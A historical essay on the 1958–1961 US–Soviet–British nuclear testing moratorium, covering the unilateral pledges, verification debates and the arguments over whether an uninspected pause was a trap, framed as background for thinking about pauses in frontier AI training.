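# The 1958–1961 Nuclear Testing Moratorium and Its Lessons for AI Pauses

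## How three separate promises stopped nuclear testing in 1958

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the only states with nuclear weapons when the pause began, stopped testing them from November 1958 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed. Historians call the pause a moratorium, meaning an announced stop that the parties can end at will. Each government issued its own declaration instead of signing a joint agreement, and each judged for itself whether the others were keeping their promises. Because the pause relied on promises alone, it bears on whether rival AI developers could pause the training of their most capable models without a treaty or inspectors.

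### Why states tested, and why others objected

A nuclear test is the explosion of a device to find out whether it works and what it does. Weapon designers in the 1950s could not confidently predict the yield of a new design (the energy it would release). They measured yield in kilotons or megatons, meaning thousands or millions of tons of TNT. By 1958 they already had very large bombs, but they wanted light ones because missiles could carry only limited weight.

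The State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* sets out what the Americans still hoped to learn. The group, chaired by the physicist Hans Bethe, reported to President Dwight Eisenhower's security council in March 1958. It expected the United States to have tested designs in every weight class from 100 to 20,000 pounds by the end of that year. The heavy warheads were close to the practical limit, but the light ones could still be improved a great deal. Most of the expected gains depended on two techniques. In a two-stage weapon, a small fission explosion, the primary, sets off a much larger fusion one. In a boosted weapon, a little fusion fuel inside the fission core raises the yield, so the designer needs less uranium or plutonium. Laboratory work alone would not be enough. The group thought a useful test of a light two-stage warhead needed perhaps a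 quarter of the full yield.

Most tests took place in the open air and left radioactive fragments of split atoms in the fireball. If the fireball touched the ground, it drew up soil that carried the fragments back down as fallout. The heavier grains landed downwind within hours, but the finest stayed aloft for months and came down across the world, so fallout could reach countries that had no part in the tests. Underground tests contain most of the radioactivity, but as late as August 1958 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which built American weapons, counted only one such explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot.

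Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. Bravo, an American shot in the Pacific on 28 February 1954 (Greenwich time), turned fallout into a world issue. It yielded fifteen megatons, about a thousand times the Hiroshima bomb and more than double what its designers expected. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed anyone's health, while its internal studies raised doubts about strontium-90, a fission product that behaves like calcium and so gets into milk and bone. Burr and Montford also cite a 2001 US government study that tentatively estimated that 1950s fallout may have killed more than 11,000 Americans.

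Within weeks of the Bravo test, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a standstill on testing. In the United States, public support for a ban rose from 20 per cent in 1954 to 63 per cent in 1957. In May 1954 Eisenhower told his security council that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot", and complained that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials believed that testing kept the United States ahead, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them.

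The Soviet Union had been proposing a test ban since 1955, but the Western powers wanted any halt to come with inspection and a broader agreement. In *Nuclear Test*, a statement to parliament, Australian prime minister Menzies (1961) recalled that in August 1957 the West had offered a two-year suspension, during which the parties would work out a system to keep all new uranium and plutonium out of weapons. The Soviet Union refused.

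### The decree of 31 March

In late March 1958 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the Soviet Union to announce a halt to testing before the United States did. His *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* records an intelligence estimate that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might do so within two or three days. Dulles wanted Eisenhower to announce first that the United States did not intend to test for two years after its coming series in the Pacific. Strauss opposed the idea, as did the deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Nathan Twining. Twining thought the allies might conclude that the Americans had become frightened. Dulles dropped the proposal.

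On 31 March the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, decreed an end to Soviet tests. *End of Nuclear Tests* (1958), a newspaper report of Khrushchev's message to Eisenhower, said the Soviet Union was "unilaterally" ending tests of all kinds of atomic and hydrogen weapons as of that day, but would consider itself free of the commitment if other nuclear powers refused to do the same. The Supreme Soviet also appealed to the British Parliament. *Appeal by Russia* reported the legislators' argument that every explosion added to radioactive deposits that harmed the living and their descendants.

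Soviet crews had set off about fifteen devices since January, the last on 22 March, and the American series, Hardtack I, was a few weeks away. The Soviet Union could therefore stop with little immediate disruption, since its scientists would have spent the next months on analysis and preparation anyway, whereas the United States could stop only by cancelling tests that were nearly ready. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a case study for the research organisation CNA, concludes that the Soviet leadership timed the decree for short-term advantage. That seems right, though Dulles had just abandoned a similar plan to announce a stop after the American series was finished.

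The American reply came within an hour. The Press' *World Reactions To Soviet A-Bomb Move* (1958) reported that US officials privately conceded that the Soviet action was a "shrewdly-timed psychological step". In public, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cessation of Nuclear Tests?* (1958), they objected that it offered no assurance against cheating. Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev with some anger on 8 April. He found it peculiar that the Soviet Union, having just finished an unusually intense series of tests, should promise in bold headlines not to test again but reserve the right, in small type, to do so if the United States went ahead with its long-announced series.

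Eisenhower went ahead with the test series and enlarged it. According to McDonnell, he told the Atomic Energy Commission to add tests because he might announce a pause when they were over. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958) records that in July he still thought the commission should "tack on" any further shots that it and the Pentagon really needed, since a political decision was probably near. By Khrushchev's count, the Americans set off more than thirty devices in the Pacific between 28 April and 26 July.

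### The experts in Geneva

Meanwhile Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed with Khrushchev to ask scientists a narrower question, whether monitors could catch a state that broke a test ban. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 and considered four kinds of evidence. Aircraft and ground stations can collect radioactive debris from the air. Acoustic instruments can detect an explosion's pressure wave, radio receivers its electromagnetic pulse, and seismographs its shock through the ground. Seismographs matter most for underground tests, but small earthquakes produce similar signals.

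The experts designed a network of monitoring stations, called control posts, to hold all these instruments, with some posts inside the countries being monitored. They considered networks of 650 and 170 posts and chose 170. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for a meeting in Washington on 8 August records the official Philip Farley explaining that 650 posts would detect and identify explosions down to one kiloton, while 170 would do so down to five kilotons with 90 per cent reliability and have some limited capability below that. Burr and Montford summarise the report as finding that the 170-post network could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and nine in ten underground tests down to five.

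The report was vague about who would staff the posts and how the controlling body would decide that a suspicious tremor justified sending foreign inspectors to the site. Its figures for underground tests also rested on very little data, and American scientists revised them within months. Both governments welcomed the report anyway. Eisenhower concluded that because supervision was technically possible, the parties could now negotiate a controlled ban, while Khrushchev concluded that there was no longer any excuse for not stopping at once.

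### Who would gain from a stop

While the scientists met, Eisenhower's officials were still arguing, as they had been since before the Soviet decree, over whether stopping tests would help or hurt the United States. Quarles (1958) sent the Bethe group the Pentagon's position on 21 March in *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Quarles)*. He accepted that American weapons had a higher yield for their weight than Soviet ones and that continued testing would probably narrow the gap. But he concluded that stopping would work to the country's "distinct disadvantage" unless it was part of wider measures under an agreed system of control.

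The United States had reason to keep testing even though it was ahead and testing would help the Soviet Union catch up. According to the Bethe group's report, the two countries needed different warheads. Soviet rockets could lift heavier warheads, so cruder designs were good enough. The United States wanted a missile with a range of 1,500 miles, where the Soviet Union seemed content with about 1,000, and a submarine missile with twice the range the Soviet Union needed. Those longer ranges required lighter warheads. The United States also wanted small battlefield weapons to offset the larger armies of the Soviet bloc. By the end of 1958 the Soviet Union would probably have warheads good enough for most of its major military needs, while the better American designs would still fall short of American requirements.

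The same report also includes the opposing argument. If both countries kept testing indefinitely, the group expected them to reach much the same physical limits, with the Soviet Union improving faster because it had further to go. The American lead would therefore shrink, and a stop would preserve it for a while. The group could not agree whether a stop would be a net advantage or disadvantage.

Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, took up this second line. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) enclosed the record of a meeting on 26 April at which Killian reported that the President's Science Advisory Committee favoured an inspected suspension after Hardtack on military and technical grounds. Its members questioned the need for five more years of testing to make marginal improvements. Strauss answered that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union with proven warheads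 of up to four megatons and missiles to deliver them, and the United States without defences. He added that the danger to humanity was nuclear war, not tests. Dulles was more concerned about allies than warheads, and warned that unless the United States did something to show that it favoured reducing arms, it might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years.

By the meeting of 8 August, John McCone had succeeded Strauss, and he proposed a compromise. Each side could test underground without limit, or could keep testing above ground if the fission yield spreading beyond the test sites stayed under one megaton a year. This would have prevented much of the fallout. Dulles rejected it with some regret because he thought the Soviet Union would refuse it and the Geneva talks had raised expectations too high for half-measures. McCone also worried that a long suspension might break up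 the teams in the weapons laboratories. Partly for that reason, Dulles preferred a 24-month suspension to the 36 months in the draft. Quarles repeated that "we do lose militarily in a test cessation", but he accepted that the United States could no longer back out.

The final argument took place at the White House on 18 August, the last day of Hardtack I. In McDonnell's account, Quarles told Eisenhower that a suspension would be "disadvantageous militarily" unless the political gains outweighed the harm, and Killian replied that, given the American lead, a pause would favour the United States. Without deciding between them, Eisenhower said that disagreement about the balance of advantage was one element of the question, and that some opponents were considering only military and technical matters and ignoring the country's standing in the world. He then approved a lightly revised version of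 the State Department's proposal. Quarles and Killian had much the same technical estimates, but they disagreed over whether to compare the two arsenals or to ask what each country still lacked, and more data on warheads could not have settled that.

### The August offers and the Soviet answer

Four days later, Eisenhower (1958) made the offer public in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*. If the other testing powers agreed in principle to negotiate a ban with international control, the United States would suspend its own tests for one year from the start of the talks, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". His negotiators would be ready by 31 October. Under the eventual agreement, the suspension could continue year by year, provided that the inspection system was working and the parties were making progress on major arms control measures.

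Britain announced a similar one-year suspension on the same day, 22 August. The British had resisted a stop while they lacked the data to perfect their own hydrogen bomb. In July, an amendment to the US Atomic Energy Act allowed the United States to share more nuclear information with them, which removed much of their reason for resisting. Britain still began a new test series on the day of its announcement.

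Khrushchev replied at the end of the month, and Arkadev (1958), in *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*, passed his reply to the United Nations. The Soviet Union agreed to talks starting on 31 October, proposed holding them in Geneva, and suggested that two or three weeks would be enough. It rejected the Western conditions outright. Khrushchev called a one-year suspension meaningless, since one year was "precisely the time required" to prepare the next series of tests. American officials had worried about giving this impression. Goodpaster, in *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, records a discussion of a nine-month pause, whose drawback was that the United States would seem to be stopping only until it was ready to test again in mid-1959.

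In the same replies, Khrushchev argued that the United States and Britain had released the Soviet Union from its 31 March promise by continuing to test, and he quoted the decree's exit clause. The Soviet government thus agreed to attend a conference on ending tests while declaring itself free to test, and it offered nothing to match the West's proposed one-year suspension.

All three powers then hurried to test in the weeks that remained. The Soviet Union resumed on 30 September, and McDonnell counts 17 Soviet tests by the end of October. The Americans ran a second series, Hardtack II, in Nevada. Some of its shots tested whether seismographs could tell an underground explosion from a small earthquake. Time (1958) called one of the last, an underground shot of about 20 kilotons, proof that the Soviet Union could carry out important underground tests without telltale fallout. The magazine also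 reported that many policy planners were uneasy about stopping without provision for inspection. Eisenhower said soon afterwards that there had been "more testing than thinking".

The United States and Britain suspended testing from 31 October, when the talks opened. The Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November, but Eisenhower kept the American suspension in place. After that, all three countries observed the moratorium.

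### The three pledges side by side

| | United States | Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of declaration | 22 August 1958 | 22 August 1958 | 31 March 1958 |
| Promise | Withhold tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons | Suspend nuclear tests | End all tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons |
| Duration | One year from 31 October 1958 | One year from 31 October 1958 | No fixed term |
| Condition | Talks begin; the Soviet Union does not test | Talks begin on 31 October; the Soviet Union does not test | The other nuclear powers stop too |
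| Status on 31 October 1958 | In force | In force | Void, by Khrushchev's own statement of August |

The last row differs from the others because no Soviet promise was in force when Soviet testing stopped on 3 November. The chronology Menzies attached to his statement lists no new promise until August 1959, when the Soviet government resolved not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. Only in that case would it be "free of this pledge", according to *Atom Tests*, a news agency report from Moscow. For almost ten months, the Soviet Union refrained from testing without a promise in force.

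No common text existed to settle what had been promised, and even the American promise had more than one version. Eisenhower's statement set one condition for the first year, that the Soviet Union not resume testing. By the end of October, according to Time, the State Department and Foreign Office position was that the Russians must set off no explosion that Western monitors could detect and must keep negotiating towards a workable inspection system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, as offering a year's suspension "without controls, unless the Soviet Union continues testing". Menzies remembered the Soviet decree as a six-month suspension, but the terms Khrushchev sent to Eisenhower contain no such limit.

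The parties also did not define a test. Eisenhower left explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, to the future treaty, although General Alfred Starbird of the Atomic Energy Commission had warned on 8 August that they could hide weapons tests. At the same meeting, Jerome Wiesner, a scientist, asked whether the Pentagon would want to test explosions of, say, 50 tons even under the larger network of 650 stations. Quarles replied that all tests too small to detect reliably should continue. The State Department reserved its position. The public declaration set no minimum size and did not settle whether these small tests could continue.

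No inspection system had yet been built. The Bethe group had estimated that a monitoring network inside the Soviet Union and China would need about two years after an agreement to become fully operational. On that estimate, the promised year would end before any inspection system could be working, which was one of Eisenhower's conditions for continuing the suspension.

The declarations had no exit procedure either. A government that suspected another of cheating had nowhere to take the complaint and no agreed standard of proof, and a government that wanted to resume testing did not have to warn the others. When the American pledge expired at the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to test but promised to announce any resumption in advance. By then Britain had promised not to test as long as useful discussions continued at Geneva, and the Soviet promise depended on Western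 conduct.

### Dates, March 1958 to September 1961

The dates come mainly from Menzies and McDonnell.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March 1958 | The Supreme Soviet decrees an end to Soviet tests |
| 28 April–18 August 1958 | The United States conducts Hardtack I |
| 1 July–21 August 1958 | The Conference of Experts meets in Geneva |
| 22 August 1958 | The United States and Britain offer a one-year suspension |
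| 30 August 1958 | The Soviet Union accepts talks and rejects the Western conditions |
| 31 October 1958 | Test ban talks open in Geneva; the American and British suspension begins |
| 1 and 3 November 1958 | The Soviet Union conducts its last tests before the pause |
| 26 August 1959 | The United States extends its suspension to the end of the year |
| 28 August 1959 | The Soviet Union pledges not to resume unless the Western powers do |
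| 29 December 1959 | Eisenhower declares the United States free to test from 1 January, but promises notice |
| 11 February 1960 | The United States proposes a ban that exempts underground tests below seismic magnitude 4.75 |
| 13 February 1960 | France explodes its first nuclear device |
| 19 March 1960 | The Soviet Union accepts the magnitude limit if all parties also refrain from smaller tests during a research programme |
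| 1 May 1960 | The Soviet Union shoots down an American U-2 spy plane |
| 21 March 1961 | The Geneva talks resume under President John F. Kennedy |
| 4 June 1961 | Khrushchev gives Kennedy a memorandum on the test ban in Vienna |
| 30 August 1961 | The Soviet Union announces that it will resume testing |
| 1 September 1961 | The Soviet Union tests |
| 15 September 1961 | The United States resumes testing underground |

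## The case that an uninspected pause is a trap

On 2 March 1962, six months after the Soviet Union ended the pause, President Kennedy announced that the United States would test in the atmosphere again. In his address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), he said that Americans had learned enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Most of his government already agreed. In October 1961, according to a State Department record, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told colleagues that they all found an uncontrolled moratorium unacceptable.

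The Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon had been building this case since 1959. Put together, their arguments form a chain:

1. A closed country can test, or prepare to test, without anyone knowing. An open one cannot.
2. While the open country is not testing, its rival has no reason to accept inspectors, so the pause stays uninspected.
3. The open country's weapons laboratories meanwhile lose people and skill.
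4. Public opinion makes it costly for the open country to leave first, so it stays until its rival chooses to go.

If all four hold, the pause ends on the day that suits the closed country, with its rival unready.

### The fear of secret tests

Early critics mostly worried about falling behind. In autumn 1959 Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, said on television that the United States should resume testing, perhaps underground, where there would be no fallout. TIME (1959) reported his remarks and added that the pause had already delayed a smaller warhead for the Minuteman missile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that if the Soviet Union tested in secret, the American stockpile could quickly become obsolete.

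Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, made this argument on 28 July 1961, five weeks before the Soviet Union resumed testing. In *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President’s Adviser on Disarmament*, he recommended preparing to test because the government could not tell whether the Soviet Union was already testing. He knew that the Soviet Union had a motive to test, that there was unexplained activity at suitable sites, that underground tests carried "next to no risk of detection", and that Soviet negotiators had refused any arrangement that would reassure him. He conceded that, politics aside, the case for resuming would be weaker if he could be sure the Soviet Union was not testing.

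A panel of scientists led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky had just studied the same question for Kennedy. Its findings, in the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* (1961), were less alarming.

| Situation | McNamara's view | The Panofsky panel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries test | No worse than even for the United States, and new weapons would probably matter more to it | Both soon reach about the same level of warhead technology |
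| Neither tests | The Soviet Union could gain, through espionage and looser limits on laboratory experiments | The United States keeps some technological superiority for some time |
| Only the Soviet Union tests, in secret | Grave danger, possibly the loss of the American missile deterrent | The Soviet Union could take the lead after three to four years of extensive testing |

By the panel's estimates, resuming tests meant giving up a lead that an honest pause would preserve, to guard against a Soviet lead that only cheating could produce. Whether that was worthwhile depended on how likely cheating was, and McNamara gave no figure. His research director, Brown (1961), replied to the panel in *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (Brown)* that it was prudent to assume the worst. He wanted the panel to allow for possible secret tests since November 1958, which would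 mean that nearly three of the three to four years might already have passed. He still agreed that a few more months of delay would probably make little military difference. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did not object to a "reasonable delay" either, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*.

### Komer's concession

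The most candid statement of the case came from Robert W. Komer, who doubted most of it. On 19 May 1961, in *Memorandum From Robert W. Komer of the National Security Council Staff*, he sent McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, comments on a Pentagon paper about resuming tests. He still saw "no great military gain" in resuming if the Soviet Union did too. He thought the United States was probably well ahead and had many interesting new designs in view, but that the Soviet Union would presumably reach them in time. He noted that much of the Pentagon's case was a fear of Soviet gains if the United States did not test.

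Komer went through the promised weapons one by one. The Pentagon said new designs would let it produce thousands of nuclear weapons cheaply, which he thought clashed with the administration's new strategic thinking. Smaller and cheaper warheads would not, in his view, give the country a whole new capability. Smaller long-range missiles would be "swell", but he asked whether there was an imperative need for them. He took missile defence more seriously, though nobody could be sure tests would produce anything new there.

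Komer thought the "guts of the military case" was the growing risk of secret Soviet tests. Intelligence could not show whether any had taken place, but the Soviet Union's technical reasons for testing were growing, "just like ours". Its ability to hide tests was presumably growing too, since it had had more time to study the problem. American worries would therefore grow every year. Komer concluded that the real case for resuming tests was political, and that neither side could expect "a real jump" on the other if both tested. But he granted that a country observing an unpoliced pause might end up "in a real box" as secret testing became more likely.

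Komer inferred that Soviet cheating was becoming more likely because motive and opportunity were increasing. By his own account, the American motive was increasing too, and the United States was not cheating. His reasoning is valid, but his conclusion depends on the premise that the Soviet government would act on motives that the American government resisted. He did not establish that premise, and many of his colleagues took it for granted.

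### Preparing out of sight

After the Soviet Union openly resumed testing in September 1961, critics of the moratorium no longer needed to prove that it had tested in secret. In *Letter from Seaborg to Rusk, October 7*, Glenn Seaborg (1961), chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged Rusk to oppose any new uncontrolled moratorium, with or without a time limit. For 34 months, he wrote, the United States had had no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was testing. Even if it had not tested, he argued, it had shown that it could agree to a pause and be fully prepared when it wanted to leave, whereas "the dictates of our open society" had limited American preparations.

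This argument is stronger than McNamara's because it still holds now that we know nobody cheated. It also changes the accusation, since no government had promised in 1958 to stop preparing. The United States was as free to prepare as the Soviet Union, but it lacked secrecy. McNamara doubted that his department could keep preparations out of the news, and proposed to announce them. In 1959 John McCone, Seaborg's predecessor, had refused to run safety experiments that would have released a little nuclear energy, because reporters who followed the laboratories would call them weapons tests.

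But officials also chose not to prepare. Notes in the Marshall Islands nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, record no budget for test readiness at the Nevada site between June 1960 and early 1961. In January 1961 General Starbird of the Atomic Energy Commission asked for plans to conduct about six important tests at three to six months' notice, and stressed that nobody should get the impression that testing was about to resume. McNamara estimated that six months of preparation would cost $31–36 million, less than a tenth of the cost of the two-year series he wanted. The United States was too open to prepare for a surprise test, but a government willing to announce its preparations could have bought a good deal of readiness.

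McNamara feared that the Soviet Union would stretch the definition of a test by allowing itself larger laboratory experiments, but the United States could stretch it too. In August 1961, after Seaborg asked for more leeway, Kennedy raised the American limit for such experiments from the equivalent of ten pounds of TNT to one ton, about two hundred times as much.

### The lost reason to accept inspectors

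At Geneva, according to a United Nations account, the Soviet Union still wanted to stop testing first and settle the controls afterwards. An uninspected pause let it do so without making any concession. Dulles's successor, Christian Herter, warned Eisenhower in April 1959 that offering a long uncontrolled moratorium on tests outside the atmosphere would undercut the principle of effective control and was unlikely to make the Soviet Union negotiate more seriously. As the talks dragged on, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, many officials came to fear that the pause was giving the Soviet Union what it wanted.

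They also feared that a pause would weaken their own bargaining position. In December 1959, when the American pledge was about to expire, Vice President Richard Nixon wondered whether the United States would have to take "the best inspection system we can settle for" if public opinion kept the pause going anyway (State Department, *Memorandum of Meeting*, 1959). By 1961 this had become the standard argument for a deadline. McCloy (1961), in *Memorandum from McCloy to Bundy, May 16*, enclosed a draft letter in which Kennedy would tell Macmillan that Khrushchev had to see renewed testing as the alternative to a treaty. In his address, Kennedy said the "basic lesson" of 353 negotiating sessions was that the Soviet Union would not accept an effective ban while talks or an uninspected pause could keep the West from testing.

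The logic is hard to fault, since a government has little reason to make concessions for what it already has, but the evidence is more mixed. Soviet scientists endorsed a network of control posts in August 1958, while the Americans were still testing in the Pacific. The Soviet government also made concessions during the pause. In late 1959 it agreed to re-examine the detection of underground tests, which the Federation of American Scientists took as a reason not to resume testing, and in March 1960 it agreed to discuss a treaty with a seismic threshold. Someone who believes in leverage could reply that the first concession came as the American pledge was running out and the second after Eisenhower had declared himself free to test. A year later, when the United States had still not resumed testing, the Soviet Union went back on its agreement to a single impartial administrator. The State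 Department's *Airgram From the Department of State* (1961) describes the Soviet alternative, a council of three whose members could each block any action.

Events after 1961 count against the argument. If the uninspected pause had been the reason the Soviet Union refused inspectors, renewed American testing should have changed its mind. The United States resumed testing in September 1961 and continued for nearly two years, but the Soviet Union still did not accept the inspection that the West wanted. Renewed testing may have helped to produce the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but the treaty left out underground tests, the ones for which the West had demanded inspectors.

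### Laboratories on standby

At the December 1959 meeting McCone warned again that the laboratories would deteriorate, along with the stockpile, during the several years it would take to install an inspection system. Kennedy made the argument more fully in 1962, when he rejected another pause with preparations kept constantly ready, an idea he expected some people to suggest. He said a free society could not keep "top-flight scientists" concentrating on an experiment that might never take place, or keep large laboratories alert while they waited for another country to break its word. He added that the government had studied the idea and found it "impossible of execution".

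Neither man gave a figure for departures. According to notes published by ICAAD, John Foster, a weapons scientist, wrote during the Soviet series of 1961 that a comparable programme needed about a year of preparation and that the Americans were not ready to compete. He added that they could within months make high-yield proof tests of designs "weaponized during the moratorium". So the designers had kept working, but the capacity to mount large and useful tests had run down. Such tests take drilled shafts, instruments and crews as well as physicists. An introduction to William Ogle's history of the return to testing calls the experience "technically agonizing" and very costly.

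It was also disputed whether the designers urgently needed tests. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told the December meeting that a review panel had found no need for immediate testing to complete the systems in development, though it considered questions about the safety of existing weapons urgent. In July 1961 Panofsky's group, which included Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, likewise judged that none of the proposed tests was so urgent that a reasonable delay would be critical.

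Kennedy soon softened his verdict on standby. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963), he postponed underground tests during new talks with the Soviet Union while keeping "the capability and readiness" to resume at any time. He ruled out only an "indefinite" moratorium. This shows that a short standby was feasible, but his laboratories had just finished more than a year of testing, so it is little evidence about a standby lasting three years.

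### The price of leaving first

The American officials who met in December 1959 predicted fairly well how hard it would be to resume testing. Nixon said that Eisenhower would soon come home from a foreign tour as a sort of "prince of peace" and could not order tests within about sixty days unless the Soviet Union did something egregious. Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, said that two summit meetings, a presidential visit to the Soviet Union and the American elections might each become a reason to wait. Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security assistant, asked whether in practice the United States would ever resume. It was free to do so from 1 January 1960 but did not test until the Soviet Union had.

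Seaborg concluded that a time limit would not help, because any limit would be "extended and re-extended" until the Soviet Union saw an advantage in leaving, and at each expiry the Americans would have to be the ones to refuse. Foreign opinion made refusal difficult. McCloy, in *Memorandum From the President’s Adviser on Disarmament (McCloy) to President Kennedy*, thought that resuming tests without a new and serious attempt at a treaty would alienate major allies, including Britain. Even in November 1961, after the Soviet test series, the United Nations General Assembly voted 71 to 20 for a renewed moratorium, against the wishes of both the Western nuclear powers and the Soviet bloc. Rusk (1961), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, had warned the president to expect to be in the minority.

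The documents support the claim that opinion held the Americans back. There is less support for the other half of the argument, that a dictatorship loses little by leaving. *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8* (Bundy, 1961) reports Kistiakowsky's belief that the Russians were "champing at the bit" and hoped the Americans would test first and open the way for them. If he was right, the Soviet leaders also saw a disadvantage in going first, though they eventually did so. Opinion inside the United States was also divided. McCone told the December meeting that probably 80 per cent of the congressional committee on atomic energy wanted tests to resume right after 1 January. Leaving also became much easier once another country had left, and Kennedy authorised underground tests four days after the first Soviet shot.

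### What would refute the case

Soviet records showing that no secret tests took place between November 1958 and September 1961 would refute McNamara's worst fear and remove the danger on which Komer based the military case. They would not refute Seaborg's argument about preparation. That would require evidence that the Soviet Union gained little by resuming tests first, or that the United States could have stayed ready at a tolerable cost. Staffing records could settle the dispute over the laboratories if they showed that few key people left.

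A pause is a trap only if it leaves a country worse off than it would have been without one, but the critics seldom compared the moratorium with the alternative, which was three more years of testing by everybody. The Bethe group had expected further testing to shrink the American lead, and a State Department paper of August 1958 concluded that an earlier halt would have preserved much more of it. If they were right, the Americans might have entered September 1961 with a larger lead than continued testing would have left them, even though they were less ready to test.

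## The case that the pause was worth having

Defenders of the moratorium first compare it with three more years of testing, which its critics seldom did. In the almost 34 months between 3 November 1958 and 1 September 1961, the three powers carried out no known nuclear explosions, apart from American experiments so small that they released almost no nuclear energy. By Burr and Montford's count, the three had averaged a little over three atmospheric tests a month from 1953 to 1958. At that rate, they would have carried out about 110 more during the pause.

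The pause also survived several events that could have ended it. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced that underground tests would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The American pledge ran out that December. In February 1960 France tested its first device, and the Soviet government could have said this freed it from its promise, which depended on Western restraint. Three months later the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and the Paris summit, where the leaders had hoped to settle the remaining terms of a treaty, collapsed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union refrained from testing throughout these events.

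In a March 1960 letter that McDonnell quotes, Kennedy, then a senator, promised Eisenhower that he would "carry out in good faith any moratorium" Eisenhower extended beyond his own term. Two days after the November election, Robert Wilson, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave a speech arguing for an early return to underground tests. Kennedy kept the pause anyway when he took office, and in the spring of 1961 his negotiators took new compromise proposals to Geneva.

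### Whether anyone was holding back

A pause can last a long time without requiring much restraint if nobody has anything ready to test. That fairly describes the moratorium's first year, because all three countries had just finished testing and needed months to prepare new devices.

After that, the evidence of restraint comes from the arguments inside each government. By late 1959 the Pentagon was pressing for tests, but Eisenhower ordered none even after the American pledge expired. In April 1961 Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told Kennedy's National Security Council that catching a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck", but Kennedy still showed little enthusiasm for resuming. According to Burr and Montford, Khrushchev also faced pressure from his military to break the pause. Leaders on both sides resisted this pressure for a long time, which is about as good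 a sign of restraint as documents can give.

Solly Zuckerman, then chief scientific adviser to the British defence ministry, raised a harder objection. *For British eyes only*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on papers the British government had opened after thirty years, cites him as its source. Zuckerman said Britain had not appreciated that American and Soviet weapons experts were planning their countries' largest ever test programmes during the pause. On this view, the two governments kept their promises but the arms race continued.

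The test counts support him up to a point. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, all after the pause ended. Averaged over the fifty months from November 1958 to December 1962, that is at least four a month, a higher rate than before the pause. So by the end of 1962, the moratorium had probably not reduced the total number of tests.

It is less clear how much of that burst came from the pause. The two countries were by then in a crisis over Berlin, where Khrushchev was threatening to cut off the Western-held part of the city, and they might well have tested more anyway. Zuckerman's remark also fits the Soviet Union better than the United States. McDonnell, citing two historians, notes that the first American series after the pause had little scientific value because officials put it together at short notice and with poor instruments. That is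 hard to reconcile with nearly three years of planning, though the American designers had certainly kept designing weapons.

In October 1959 Eisenhower also approved a set of experiments for the following January, each with a nuclear yield of less than one pound of TNT. McDonnell cannot tell whether they were meant to make weapons safer or to find out whether a country could muffle an underground test. He thinks experiments of this kind broke at least the spirit of the moratorium.

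### Britain's wish to keep the pause

Britain pressed hardest for the pause to continue and was ready to accept weaker controls than the Americans were. In November 1958 Hans Bethe warned Christian Herter, then acting secretary of state, that the British would settle for "substantially less than we will", because they regarded any controls the Soviet Union accepted as "gravy". When Macmillan came to Washington the following March, worried about Berlin and the stalled talks, he argued against raising the new doubts about detection at Geneva. He also opposed letting underground tests continue, since any permitted testing would give a loophole to countries that wanted their own bomb.

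That autumn the British proposed a three-year moratorium on underground tests. Herter feared that the West would "get nothing in return". In March 1960 the Soviet Union offered to accept the American seismic threshold if everyone also observed a moratorium on smaller tests. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to refuse. Macmillan, who was about to visit Eisenhower, strongly favoured accepting. Burr and Montford judge that this made it harder to reject the offer outright. Eisenhower agreed to pause the small tests, but for much less than the four or five years Khrushchev had suggested.

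Historians disagree about why the British were so willing. *'So sophisticated and so barbarous'*, a 2023 conference paper by Richard Moore of King's College London, describes a common explanation among them, that Britain could safely support arms control once it had tested hydrogen bombs and renewed its atomic relationship with the United States in 1957–58. Moore thinks this is too cynical. He finds that Britain was "always reluctant to test" and that Macmillan, whose phrase gave the paper its title, literally prayed for a ban.

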